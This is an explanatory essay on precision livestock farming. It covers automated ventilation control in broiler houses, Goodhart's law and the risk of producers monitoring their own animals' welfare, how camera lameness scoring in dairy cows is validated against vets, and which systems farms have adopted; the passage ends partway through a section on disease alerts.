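# Can an automated farm system be trusted to monitor the welfare it is paid to trade off?

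## What does an automated livestock system measure and control?

Precision livestock farming (PLF) systems monitor farm animals, their products or their surroundings in real time, and then either inform the farmer or activate an automatic control. *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) drew this working definition from the many then in circulation. The monitoring is continuous and automated, with tools that include cameras, microphones, floor scales and gas sensors in the building, and tags that the animals wear or swallow. Software turns the readings into information a farmer can act on, such as the average weight of a flock or a warning that pigs have begun to cough. The name dates from the start of this century, and researchers held the first conference on the subject in 2003.

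The case for precision livestock farming (PLF) rests on the number of animals on a farm. A single house of broilers, chickens kept for meat, can hold tens of thousands of birds, and conventional breeds reach slaughter weight in five or six weeks, so no farmer can examine each bird in that time. Werkheiser (2020), in *Technology and responsibility*, describes the promise of PLF as the attention of a farmer who knows every animal, on a farm too large for any farmer to know them all.

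The same tools can also raise output, and sales have favoured that use more than research has. Rowe and colleagues counted 264 publications on poultry. Animal health and welfare was the only goal in 105 of them and production the only goal in 72, but 254 of the 264 described prototypes. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, cite a 2019 survey of what Italian farms had adopted, which put automated detection of oestrus, the time when a cow can conceive, at 48.6% and automated monitoring for walking problems at 0.2%. They suggest that some farmers may avoid welfare monitoring because it could expose them to inspection. The business that sells the meat, milk or eggs often owns the instruments that would detect poor welfare, and it has an interest in what they report.

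### A control loop in one broiler house

Werkheiser borrows the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop control from process engineering. Control is closed-loop if a measurement of the result automatically returns to the system as an input. It is open-loop if nobody measures the result, or if the measurement does not return automatically. For example, a fan on a thermostat is closed-loop, while a fan on a timer is open-loop.

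The founders of precision livestock farming (PLF) wanted control systems to respond to measurements of the animal itself. In a 2004 conference paper, *Automatic On-Line Monitoring of Animals by Precision Livestock Farming*, Berckmans complained that the climate and feeding equipment in most modern livestock houses measured nothing about the animals. He set three conditions: continuous measurement of some animal variable, a running prediction of that variable, and an algorithm that compares the two and raises an alarm or takes action.

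*Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate* (Daniel, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial broiler house in Namwon, South Korea, that is 87 metres long and 14 metres wide, with room for 30,000 birds. Instruments at four points along its length, 0.7 metres above the floor, measure temperature and humidity. Six scales on the floor weigh the birds. The controller averages the four temperature readings to estimate conditions in the house. This estimate is rough because an average can hide one hot corner.

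The operator sets the target by entering the temperature at which each level of ventilation should start. These settings change with the birds' age to follow the temperature at which chickens of that age grow best, and operators generally choose them by experience. Every ten seconds the controller compares the estimated temperature with the settings and picks one of six fan stages, from two fans switching on and off to all fourteen running continuously.

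Daniel and colleagues replaced this thermostat rule with a calculation of how much heat the fans must carry out of the building:

*heat to remove per second = (surplus heat in the indoor air ÷ 150 seconds) + heat from the birds + heat through the walls and floor*

The surplus heat is the amount that keeps the air above its target temperature, and the controller allows 150 seconds to remove it. The heat the birds produce depends on their weight, which the algorithm takes from a standard growth curve for their age. The controller then calculates how much outside air would carry that heat away and switches on enough fans to move that much air.

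The new algorithm ran in one of two identical houses for two weeks in September 2024, while the other house used the old rule. In hot weather, indoor temperatures were 1.5 to 2 °C lower under the new algorithm, and Daniel and colleagues reported 16.5% lower mortality. The mortality figure is weak evidence about the algorithm because there was only one flock in each house, and one house had 1,340 more birds than the other. The temperature difference follows more directly from what the controller does.

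The operator of this house chooses a target temperature for growth, and that setting also determines how much heat the birds have to bear. In a heatwave, the aims of production and welfare mostly agree, because overheated birds eat less and some of them die. But they conflict over when to start cooling. The algorithm starts the cooling pads, wet panels that chill the incoming air, only when the house is more than 3.5 °C above target and the air outside is at least 4.5 °C above it. Daniel and colleagues added rules of this kind partly because frequent switching wears out machinery and because some farms are short of water. The birds therefore put up with some extra warmth, and the farm saves water and repairs. That may well be a sensible trade-off, and it is written into the control code.

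Nothing in the Namwon loop measures how the birds are coping. A direct welfare estimate could be added, and researchers have built the parts. *Robust Tracking and Quantification of Open-Beak Behavior for Heat Stress Assessment* (2026) describes cameras on a trolley that pass along rows of caged broiler breeders, the parent birds of meat chickens, and track each bird to detect panting, an early sign that it is too hot. The stated aim is to let the farm adjust ventilation and cooling before the heat does harm. In 2004, Berckmans outlined a complete control loop in which a camera scored the behaviour of laying hens and a controller used the resulting welfare score to adjust temperature, humidity and air speed.

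When a controller uses both a panting rate and a growth target, somebody has to decide how much growth a given amount of panting is worth. Werkheiser argues more generally that a farm may improve profit, welfare and environmental impact together for a while, but cannot maximize all three. The trade-off then depends on who sets the priorities.

A system can also send its findings to a person instead of acting on them. FlockVision, a camera system described in International Animal Health's *Enhancing the Welfare of Broilers by Detection of Behavioural Changes*, tracks six behaviours and sends the results to the farmer's phone. Many installations both act automatically and notify someone. *A Narrative Review on Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* (Dhungana, Paneru and colleagues, 2026) mentions a poultry farm in Brunei where fans or heaters start automatically when temperature or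 air quality leaves its set range, and the manager receives a text message. The same circuits can control lighting, feed and water.

An alert doesn't help a bird until somebody responds. Conference slides by Rault (2026) list failures at this step: staff leave without passing on notes, choose the wrong treatment, or delay decisions such as killing a suffering bird because of pressure over money and time. By contrast, software to analyse the data has become easy to obtain. Rault gave ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking, a general-purpose chatbot, radio-tag records of individual free-range broilers' movements and asked it to predict the birds' future health.

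### The parties and what each of them wants

The farmer looks after the animals and usually sees the readings first. In broiler production, the birds often belong to a larger company, called an integrator, which supplies the chicks and feed and pays the farmer to raise them. According to Dhungana and colleagues, the five largest producers raised most of the roughly 9.4 billion meat chickens that the United States produced in 2024. An integrator earns money when birds grow quickly on little feed and loses money when they die or the slaughterhouse rejects them.

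A technology vendor sells the sensors and software, and has to please the farmer or integrator who pays for them. A retailer buys the meat or eggs and has a reputation to protect, so it may set welfare terms for its suppliers or ask for cameras in their sheds. An assurance scheme is a private body that writes standards, audits farms against them and lets those that pass use its label. A state inspector checks compliance with the law and can impose penalties.

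Dhungana and colleagues list farm managers, veterinarians and integrators as the users of a poultry monitoring system's output. Retailers, assurance schemes and inspectors are not on that list and mostly rely on visits and paperwork instead.

FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) reports that the egg company Noble Foods has begun a two-year project with two technology firms, AgriSound and Aviasenze, and with funding from the public agency Innovate UK. The partners are recording sound on a commercial free-range farm in East Yorkshire and at one of Noble Foods' own barn sites. Machine-learning software looks for patterns in the hens' calls and activity, and the researchers want to know whether those patterns change before problems arise with health, behaviour or housing conditions.

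The partners have not yet established that hens' sounds reflect their welfare. The project team's nickname for the device, the "Happy-o-Meter", implies much more than the evidence supports, since a change in sound might reflect illness, a draught or nothing of importance. But a microphone can run all night, whereas audits and assurance schemes give only periodic snapshots of a farm. Will Waind, the farmer hosting the free-range part of the trial, likes the idea of another set of "ears" in the shed. Emily Marshall, agriculture sustainability manager at Noble Foods, spoke of growing scrutiny of how the industry talks about hen welfare and of "going beyond assurance alone". If the device works, its readings could be used to warn the farmer and also as evidence for customers. The second use would give the company a reason to want high readings, which the farmer would not have if they were used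 only to warn him.

### Proxies, optimisers and separate duties

A welfare indicator is something measurable, such as lameness or foot sores, that people take as evidence of how well an animal is faring. Animal-based indicators come from the animal itself, while resource-based indicators, such as floor space or the number of drinkers, describe what the farm provides. Both kinds are proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. For example, the average reading of four thermometers in Namwon is a proxy for how hot the birds feel.

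An optimiser is a person, firm or program that chooses its actions to raise a score or a profit, such as a farmer working towards a bonus or a ventilation program that searches for the cheapest fan setting. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy (a measure that tracks a goal) tends to stop tracking the goal once optimisers are rewarded based on it.

Suppose a buyer paid egg farms extra for flocks that move about a lot on camera, because sick hens tend to sit still. A worker could raise the score by walking through the house just before each recording to stir up the birds, without making any hen healthier. This is proxy gaming, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. Pointing the camera at the liveliest part of the house or editing the file afterwards would be measurement tampering, which means raising the reported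 value by interfering with the sensor, the record or the scoring.

Accountants have long used separation of duties, in which one person pays the invoices and another checks the books, so that a false entry needs two people with different interests. On a farm, this means giving production decisions and the measurement of their effects to parties or systems that do not gain from the same result.

### Three degrees of merger

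Much current technology brings those duties closer together, and it does so to different degrees.

In the first degree, one firm does both jobs, perhaps with different staff and equipment. This is normal in farming, since farmers have always counted their own dead birds. The Noble Foods trial is a documented case from 2026, in which an egg company is leading the development of an instrument to measure how its hens are doing. The outside technology firms bring expertise, but they also want the product to succeed.

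In the second degree, one software product does both. In *Poultry Farm Intelligence*, Panagi, Karatsiolis and colleagues (2025) tested such a product on a commercial egg farm. Cameras and microphones produce what they call welfare indicators: a motion score, a score for unusual sounds, and the state of the feeders. These indicators are used in alerts for the farmer and in a forecasting module, which predicts egg yield and feed consumption up to ten days ahead and calculates the cost per egg. Another module combines the alerts and forecasts with the weather to recommend changes, but the farmer still decides what to do.

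A single camera can monitor both production and welfare. In June 2025, Poultry News described the farm of Will Raw, a British broiler grower, in *What if AI could run your farm better than you?*. His system, from the company Pondus, uses one camera for every 10,000 birds and takes a picture every ten minutes. The software uses the pictures to estimate the birds' weight and look for huddling and heat stress. The use of such cameras to measure production is advancing quickly. Mulhollem (2026) reports in *Camera, AI assess turkeys, predict future body weight in study* that Penn State researchers predicted the weight of individual turkeys up to three weeks ahead with about 93% accuracy.

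Equipment makers are now combining welfare monitoring with production management in the barn's own controls. Fancom, a Dutch manufacturer, sells a central barn computer that runs ventilation, heating, feed, water, lighting and weighing, and advertises it as serving "the highest profitability and animal welfare" from one point of control. In 2024, Fancom and the British monitoring firm OptiFarm began testing a model that, according to Poultry News, uses three days of data to predict what will happen in a house over the next fifteen minutes, with the birds' water intake as a key measure. In June 2026, Munters, a Swedish maker of climate-control equipment, announced that it had bought OptiFarm. Munters plans to link OptiFarm's health monitoring, which reads signals such as drinking patterns, to its Speria hardware and software. Food and Drink Technology's *Munters’ Speria brand unifies food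 tech data* (2026) lists integrators among the intended customers.

Most public information about these commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them, so it is good evidence that the products exist but poor evidence of how they affect the animals. DairyReporter's *Munters launches Speria brand as early deployments deliver measurable gains* (2026) reports early improvements in feed efficiency, mortality and emissions. Of these, only mortality directly measures harm to the animals, and it misses any suffering that doesn't kill them. Dhungana and colleagues still describe the use of connected sensors and AI in poultry farming as limited compared with other industries.

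In the third degree, one learned objective contains both production and welfare. An objective here is the formula that a program tries to maximise or minimise, and it is learned when the program adjusts it, or the weights inside it, from data. Amiri (2026), in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy*, designed a controller close to this for a barn of 120 beef cattle. Every five minutes it considers a set of possible commands to the fans, heaters and other equipment, predicts the result of each, and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

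*cost = a × discomfort + b × energy use + c × safety risk + d × conflict between devices − e × biological benefit*

The biological benefit comes from a model of cattle growth and feed use, so a command that improves growth can offset some discomfort, by an amount that depends on the weights *a* and *e*. Amiri wrote the terms of the formula by hand, while a learning component may adjust the weights or slightly change the decisions. The calculation gives only the cost of each command, without a separate welfare report.

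That barn exists only in simulation, and Amiri lists field validation as future work. Commercial suppliers have not documented a learned objective of this kind on a working farm in 2025 or 2026. However, Fancom tells customers that its system makes predictions today and "in the near future, may even make decisions".

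## How well do the indicators measure welfare when nobody is gaming them?

Welfare scientists commonly divide an animal's welfare into three components. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) lists them as basic health and functioning, affective states (emotions and moods), and natural living (the ability to live according to behavioural needs). An animal can do well on one and badly on another. A hen in a clean cage may be free of disease and still have nowhere to perch or dust-bathe, while a hen outdoors can do both but may pick up more parasites.

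The law does not settle which component matters most. The European Union's treaty has recognised animals as sentient beings since 2009 but does not define their welfare, as Linstädt, Thöne-Reineke and Merle (2024) point out in *Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality*. German law requires farmers to assess their own animals with "suitable" indicators but does not list any. The World Organisation for Animal Health uses the biologist Donald Broom's description of an animal's welfare as "its state as regards its attempts to cope with its environment".

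A high milk yield is weak evidence of good welfare in dairy cows. Linstädt and colleagues reject the long-held assumption that a cow that produces well must feel well, because breeding for yield alone has made some diseases more likely and better housing cannot prevent all of them. This rules out yield as a welfare indicator, although it would be the cheapest one because farms already record it.

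The best-known attempt to turn the concept into measurements is the Welfare Quality protocol, which came out of a project the European Commission launched in 2004. An assessor visits the farm and scores about 30 measures, most of them on the animals, under the headings of feeding, housing, health and behaviour, and the protocol combines the scores into one rating. Some of the measures are compromises. For example, Gómez and colleagues note that assessors judge prolonged hunger from the animals' body condition but judge prolonged thirst by checking the water supply, because they have no reliable sign of it in the animal.

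### Which parts of welfare the sensors reach

*Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* (Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 PLF studies by the aspect of welfare each addressed. It used the 13 indicators in a framework the European Commission drew up for its 2023–2027 farm policy.

| Indicator | Number of PLF studies |
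|---|---|
| Expression of social behaviour | 27 |
| Thermal stress | 20 |
| Absence of disease | 13 |
| Locomotion | 12 |
| Body condition | 8 |
| Mortality | 5 |
| Absence of injuries | 5 |
| Comfort around resting | 3 |
| Metabolic health | 3 |
| Individual or group housing | 3 |
| Indoor density | 1 |
| Human–animal relationship | 0 |
| Antimicrobial use | 0 |

These counts describe the field only roughly. Pastorelli and colleagues searched a single database, did not assess the studies for risk of bias, and excluded papers on behaviour or technology that lacked a physiological check. The heading "social behaviour" also covers studies of feeding, drinking, resting and walking.

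The zeros for antimicrobial use and for the relationship between animals and their handlers have different explanations. Farms and vets already log antimicrobial use in treatment and prescription records, so tracking it doesn't require a camera. No such records exist for the relationship between animals and handlers, and researchers have no standard way to measure it automatically.

Feelings are even harder to measure. Gómez and colleagues identified the lack of any technology for assessing affective states, good or bad, as an important gap in pig monitoring, and Pastorelli and colleagues still describe these states as difficult to quantify with sensors alone. A wearable sensor can record an animal's heart rate, but the rate goes up with exercise, heat, fear, pain and handling, so a high reading could have any of these causes. The variation between one heartbeat and the next carries more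 information about emotion and long-term stress. However, measuring it takes a very clean electrical signal, which a small shift of the sensor can ruin, and only four of the studies in the review measured it. One study measured oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with positive social contact, in saliva, but this requires a laboratory.

Natural behaviour falls between these extremes. Sensors readily record how long a cow lies down, stands or chews the cud. But welfare experts consulted for *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (Stygar, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) judged the tested dairy sensors useful for assessing health and feeding, and of little use for assessing what the protocol calls "appropriate behaviour".

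One criticism of the field is that it measures what is measurable rather than what is meaningful. *Information Technologies for Welfare Monitoring in Pigs* (2021) shows how this can happen without bad faith. If a researcher wants to know whether pigs have wounds, a person can count them, but not continuously, so the researcher looks for something a camera can follow all day, such as fighting. The system then needs one algorithm to find fights in the video and another to estimate wounds from fights. Most of the 101 publications in that review worked on a stand-in of this kind, and in 38% of cases they named no welfare problem and measured activity, weight, feeding or drinking in general. Those measurements may turn out to be useful, but even an accurate activity score can't be treated as a measure of welfare until someone has established its link to a welfare problem.

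### How many products anyone had tested

A system may do well on the animals its developers used to build it and badly on others. External validation tests for this by using data from different herds. Stygar and colleagues searched the market in spring 2020 and found 129 products that could help assess the welfare of dairy cattle. Researchers had externally validated 18 of them (14%), including 30% of those based on accelerometers, the motion sensors in collars and leg bands, and 10% of those based on cameras. Two thirds of the qualifying studies took place on research farms rather than commercial ones.

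Validation was further behind in pig farming. Gómez and colleagues found 83 products on sale, of which 5% had been externally validated. Only 8 of the 111 validation studies they reviewed included animals from outside the herd in which the technology was developed. *Information Technologies for Welfare Monitoring in Pigs* found proper validation in 23% of publications. That figure is higher partly because the review also accepted tests on new data from the same setting.

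All of these figures come from 2020 searches, so they describe the market at that time. More recently, *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) found 151 sensor systems for dairy cow health in articles from 2014 to 2024, and sorted them by stage of development, from a bare sensing technique to decision support. *Precision Livestock Farming and Biomedical Engineering*, a review also from 2026, suggests why the missing tests matter. Models that researchers trained and tested only on controlled laboratory data often exceeded 95% accuracy, but performance was 10–15% lower on real farms or independent data. The same review rates the evidence for tracking behaviour as strong and for early diagnosis of disease as low to moderate.

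### Scoring lameness from video

Lameness in dairy cows is a good case to examine because it is painful, common and visible. *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* (Szyc, Hebda and colleagues, 2025) cites a worldwide average lameness prevalence of 22.8%. Farmers tend to underestimate how many of their cows are lame, and scoring a large herd by eye is slow.

CattleEye, a company in Belfast, sells a system that uses an ordinary surveillance camera above the passage where cows leave the milking parlour. Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection*, describe how it works. The camera needs at least two seconds of footage, or 40 frames. Software outlines the cow, recognises her from her coat pattern and head shape, and tracks a set of reference points on her body from frame to frame.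 A neural network converts the movement of those points into a number from 0, for good mobility, to 100. The system then maps this number onto the four grades that British assessors use:

| Index | Grade | Meaning in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 0 | Not lame |
| 25 to below 50 | 1 | Not lame |
| 50 to below 75 | 2 | Lame |
| 75 and above | 3 | Lame, most severe grade |

For the 2023 study, a vet who specialised in lameness visited three herds in England and Wales about once a week during one winter and scored every milking cow. The vet could not see the system's scores, and the company could not see the vet's. This gave 6,040 pairs of scores, each matching the vet's grade with the system's average for the preceding week. In two of the herds, another vet scored the cows once, which allowed a three-way comparison on 903 animals. CattleEye funded the study, joined discussions about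 its design and approved the final text, but did not collect or analyse the data.

The system and the main vet agreed on whether a cow was lame in 87% of the pairs. A program that reported every cow as sound would have agreed with the vet in 88% of the pairs, because the vet graded the cow as lame in only 12% of them.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

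Kappa is 0 when two scorers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The program that calls every cow sound would get 0. The system gave a lame grade in 14% of its scores. Two scorers who gave lame grades at random, at rates of 12% and 14%, would agree about 77% of the time. The observed agreement was 87%, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance, and Anagnostopoulos and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40.

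The paper also reports Gwet's coefficient, which some researchers prefer to kappa for uncommon conditions because kappa can be low even when scorers rarely differ. The system scored 0.83, which counts as almost perfect agreement on the usual scale, but a program that labelled every cow as sound would score about 0.86. For uncommon conditions, readers therefore need to know how many of the affected animals the system found.

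Siachos, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested the same product on a larger scale in *Evaluation of a fully automated 2-dimensional imaging system for real-time cattle lameness*. Four trained vets held 42 scoring sessions on 11 British farms, which produced 40,116 pairs of scores. Szyc and colleagues give the number of cows as 7,709. Agreement on whether a cow was lame was again above 80%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 on the four grades, compared with 0.39 in the earlier study.

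Szyc and colleagues instead filmed cows from the side in five Polish barns and selected 832 videos. Their software marks 22 points on each cow and calculates the curve of the spine, the movement of the head and how close the hind hoof lands to the print of the front one. Vets graded the cows from 1 to 7. The best model distinguished lame cows from healthy ones with an accuracy of 0.821, compared with 0.872 for human experts on a sample of 45 videos. This accuracy is the average of the share of lame cows the model caught, which was 70%, and the share of healthy cows it identified correctly, so a program that called every cow healthy would get only 0.5.

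However, the task was easier than it would be on a working farm. Szyc and colleagues left out the borderline grades 4 and 5, on which experts disagree most. They also tested the model on each video after training it on all the others, including videos from the same barn, so the result does not measure how well the model would perform in a sixth barn.

### What agreement with a vet can prove

The two vets in the 2023 study had trained with the same expert and worked together for more than two years. On the 903 cows that both scored, their kappa for lame versus not lame was 0.41. The system's kappa was 0.37 with one vet and 0.32 with the other. Of the cows that the main vet graded as lame, the other vet and the system each graded only 51% as lame.

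Anagnostopoulos and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system performs about as well as a trained scorer, but how well it detects lameness is a separate question. Suppose a perfect instrument flagged every cow with a painful foot and no others. If researchers compared it with a vet who misses half of those cows, they would record a false alarm for each cow the vet missed. An instrument that copied the vet's mistakes would get a better result. Agreement with a fallible scorer, whether moderate or high, therefore does not establish how accurate a system is.

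Disagreements between people also affect the software, because it is trained on grades that people assigned. Szyc and colleagues asked three experts to grade the same 45 videos, and the kappas between experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. One expert graded the videos twice, and the two sets of grades agreed with a kappa of only 0.60. These figures look worse than those from the British farms because exact matches are harder with seven grades than with two. To limit the problem, senior vets wrote detailed guidelines and checked most of the training grades. This makes the grades more consistent, but it can also build one vet's habits into the model.

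Foot lesions provide a better test because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of how a cow walks. Both CattleEye studies compared scores with the lesions a vet recorded when the cows had their feet trimmed. Of the 84 cows with lesion records in the 2023 study, 21 had potentially painful lesions. The system flagged 11 of these (52%) and the vet flagged 6 (29%). The sample is too small to establish that the camera is better than the vet.

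The camera system does not consistently outperform people. Siachos and colleagues had lesion records for 2,515 cows, 758 of which a vet had also scored for mobility a few days before trimming. The vets detected 60% of the cows with severe lesions, compared with 53% for the system, and raised fewer false alarms. Lesions are an imperfect standard, since a cow may limp because of a sore joint, and researchers have to decide which lesions probably hurt. Even so, the results suggest that the camera is roughly as good as an expert's quick look at a passing cow, and that both miss a large share of the cows with severe lesions.

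### Rare problems and poor averages

The systems are weakest at finding the few cows in the worst condition. In the 2023 study, the vet gave the most severe grade 88 times and CattleEye gave it 12 times. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because averaging a week of scores pulls extreme readings towards the middle.

Poudel, Shepley and Cramer (2026), in *Dairy cattle lameness scoring systems, measures of agreement and diagnostic test evaluation*, compared two unnamed commercial camera systems with a human scorer over ten months. Each system scored about 4,000 cows. The systems detected 47% and 51% of the cows that the person had scored as lame, but only 34% and 38% of those scored as severely lame. Poudel and colleagues nevertheless describe agreement on severe lameness as near perfect, because Gwet's coefficient was 0.96 or 0.97. Fewer than 3% of the cows were severely lame, and at that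 rate a program that never reported a severe case would also score about 0.97. In a herd of 1,000 with 25 severely lame cows, the better of the two systems would find nine or ten of them and flag about 18 others by mistake.

Some of those misses may be the person's errors. But software also has little chance to learn about cases that are rare in its training data. Szyc and colleagues found no cows with the most extreme lameness in their Polish barns, so they removed the top of the standard scale, and their model has no grade for such a cow.

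Monitoring systems can also miss a condition because it is common. Many raise an alarm when an animal departs from its own past or from the rest of the group. The control scheme that Berckmans proposed in 2004, which continuously predicts some animal variable, works this way. This approach suits sudden problems, such as a failed fan or an outbreak of coughing. But if most of a flock walks badly, software that treats the flock average as healthy will not flag a bird that walks badly.

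The same can happen with a single animal. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues explain that CattleEye takes a cow's saved footage into account, so a small change in her gait can push her over the threshold even if a person would not notice it. This helps with cows who become lame later, but if a cow was already lame when the farm enrolled her, the saved footage could make her limp look like her usual walk. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but somebody has to establish it for each breed and type of housing. Gómez and colleagues write that researchers still need to find out which thresholds, and which departures from a daily pattern, are valid signs of good or poor welfare.

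### Daily scores and yearly visits

Supporters of PLF reply that these systems should be judged against the inspections that farms have now. *Precision livestock farming* (Berckmans, 2026) presents objective, round-the-clock monitoring as the main idea of the field. A full Welfare Quality visit to a dairy farm takes six to eight hours, according to Linstädt and colleagues, which makes it expensive. The assessor examines a sample of the animals on one day, and may find no trace of a heatwave or an outbreak of tail biting that came and went between yearly visits.

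CattleEye can score a cow after every milking, 14 to 21 times a week. Siachos and colleagues looked back through the daily scores of cows that turned out to have foot lesions. Those with severe lesions had higher scores than the others from 23 days before trimming, so a farmer who acted on the rise could have treated them up to three weeks earlier. When they used a month of scores instead of a single week, for example by taking each cow's average or highest score, the system detected more of the cows with lesions than the vets did. They used the thresholds that worked best, which tends to overstate performance, so the advantage may be smaller on new farms.

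There is less evidence that earlier detection reduces lameness. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports up to four times fewer cases of lameness among cows scored automatically than among cows monitored by people. The trial was on one large farm, so it cannot show how large the difference would be on other farms.

Repeated scoring reduces random errors, such as those that occur when two cows leave the parlour side by side, but a system that overlooks a certain kind of limp will overlook it every day. Both CattleEye studies used weekly average scores, which still missed nearly half of the cows with the lesions in question. Daily records do show change over time, which even a skilled assessor cannot see in a yearly visit, though the visit covers things the camera does not, such as how the cows respond to people.

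A continuous record can also be used to compare farms, which requires a common scale. In Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm*, Michael Halliwell, CattleEye's commercial director, explains that each farm can have its own threshold on the 0–100 index for putting cows on the trimming list. This is useful for planning a foot trimmer's day, but the number of cows above the threshold then depends on where the farm has set it, so a buyer or inspector would need the underlying scores to compare farms. Even those scores would not be enough if the farms used different brands of system, because the two that Poudel and colleagues tested differed by an average of 10 points on the same 100-point range.

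## Whose interests does the monitoring serve?

A farmer can use a lameness score to decide which cow to treat, a manager can use the same score to decide which cow to cull, and a supermarket can use it to advertise its milk. Monitoring is most likely to help the animals when the person who acts on the score benefits when they are well. How often that happens depends on the welfare problem.

### Where profit and welfare agree

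In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?* (2021), the Oxford zoologist Marian Dawkins describes where the interests of farmers and animals overlap. Sensors that follow animals throughout their lives can detect disease early, so the farmer can treat only the animals that need it. This takes less medicine than treating the whole group, and fewer animals die. Dawkins notes that dairy farming has gone furthest with automated health checks because a change in one cow's health noticeably affects income.

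A lame cow may fail to conceive and may give less milk. Geary (2026), in *Animal Health Ireland launches events to help farmers prevent cattle lameness*, puts the cost of lameness to Ireland's dairy herd at €145 million. An Irish farmer therefore has a financial reason to find lame cows early, whatever he or she thinks about their pain.

Retailers promote the technology on the same grounds. The trade publication FoodBev describes an AI system on 30 farms that supply the British supermarket Sainsbury's. The software suggests ways to get cows to lie down for longer, which may improve their legs and let them produce more milk from the same feed.

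Dawkins defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants, and profit gives farmers more reason to keep animals healthy than to give them what they want. For example, dairy cows will push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush they can rub against, so they evidently want it. A farmer who looks only at milk yields and vet bills has no particular reason to find this out. Dawkins concludes that the effect on animals will depend on whether people make welfare a priority in the systems they build. In 2021 she thought too few commercial farms used the technology for anyone to judge the result.

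### Where they part

The most serious conflicts come from breeding and housing, which a farm chooses before monitoring begins. Peter Stevenson of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming describes several in a conference paper, *Precision livestock farming: could it drive the livestock sector in the wrong direction?*. Fast growth is the main risk factor for leg problems in broilers. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, has reported leg abnormalities in about 30% of intensively reared broilers. In 2010 it called for fewer birds with severe walking problems, even if that meant slower growth.

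EFSA also named long-term breeding for high milk yield as the major cause of poor welfare in dairy cows. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, doubted that hens could keep laying about 300 eggs each and still have bones strong enough to avoid frequent fractures.

Pain affects a farm's accounts only if the animal eats less, produces less, needs treatment or dies early. A broiler with sore legs that can still walk to the feeder may reach slaughter weight on time, and a hen with a fractured bone can go on laying. A farmer who puts more chickens in a house may also earn more from it even if each bird does slightly worse, because the building costs the same.

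Some conflicts do not show up in any health record. *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* (Li, 2024) describes how British dairy farms used to kill many male calves at four days old because they give no milk and make poor beef. In 2021 Red Tractor, an assurance scheme that covers 95% of the country's milk, banned the routine killing of these calves. Sales of semen sorted to produce female calves then rose steeply, though the technology had existed since the 1990s. Li heard this account from an investor, so it is weak evidence of how much the rule achieved, but it illustrates how a certifier can make a neglected technology worth buying.

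Li points out that cows and pigs are each worth enough to justify individual monitoring, while chickens, which are far more numerous, are not. In the United States, the government compensates farms for flocks lost to bird flu, which reduces their financial incentive to catch an outbreak early.

### What farms have bought

The 2019 Italian survey cited by Tuyttens and colleagues shows how far purchases had followed production:

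| Automated system | Share of Italian farms |
|---|---|
| Detection of oestrus (heat) | 48.6% |
| Milk recording | 39.4% |
| Milking | 3.4% |
| Monitoring of walking problems | 0.2% |

Farmers have a clear reason to pay for heat detection. A cow has to calve to produce milk, and a farmer who misses her fertile day must wait about three weeks for the next one. Manufacturers responded to that demand. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a 2016 count of at least 11 motion-sensor products for detecting heat and only two for detecting lameness.

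These figures do not prove that farmers were indifferent to lameness. Heat sensors had performed at least as well as people watching the cows, so buyers knew what performance to expect. By contrast, *Grazing Cow Behavior's Association with Mild and Moderate Lameness* (O'Leary, Byrne and colleagues, 2020) found that commercial lameness systems were still rare and had not been independently validated.

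Many cows already wear motion sensors for heat detection, so O'Leary and colleagues tested whether similar sensors could also detect lameness. They fitted leg sensors to grazing cows in four trials and got usable data from 63 of them, which ranged from sound to moderately lame. None of the 14 behaviours they measured, including lying time and number of strides, was consistently related to how well the cows walked. A farm that bought sensors for heat detection therefore can't assume they will also detect lameness.

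The Italian survey is now old, and lameness monitoring has grown since. CattleEye, the Belfast company whose lameness camera was tested by vets on British farms, launched its system in April 2021. By March 2024, when the German machinery group GEA bought the company, the system was monitoring more than 100,000 cows worldwide, according to GEA (2024).

Assurance schemes have been slower to accept such data. A 2022 review found that only one of 19 certification standards in the European Union allowed sensors to supply welfare information directly.

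### Missed cows and unanswered alerts

O'Leary and colleagues report that farmers usually estimate the share of lame cows in their herds at a third, or even a quarter, of the true figure. In a herd with 24 lame cows, the farmer would typically estimate six to eight.

Farmers' estimates of how many of their cows are lame at all roughly match the true number that are severely lame. This suggests that many farmers notice the cows that can hardly walk but have come to see a slight limp as normal. This bias in perception costs the farmer money, because mild cases are easier to treat. The British industry also deliberately switched from "lameness" to "mobility" scoring to make the subject more palatable to farmers, and O'Leary and colleagues warn that farmers may take the gentler word less seriously.

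Software can flag cows that people miss, but someone still has to check them. Eckelkamp and Bewley (2020), in *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology*, followed 1,171 cows on four Kentucky farms for a year. Each cow wore a leg tag that measured her steps and lying time, and a collar that measured her eating time. The system raised an alert if any of these fell at least 30% below her average over the previous ten days.

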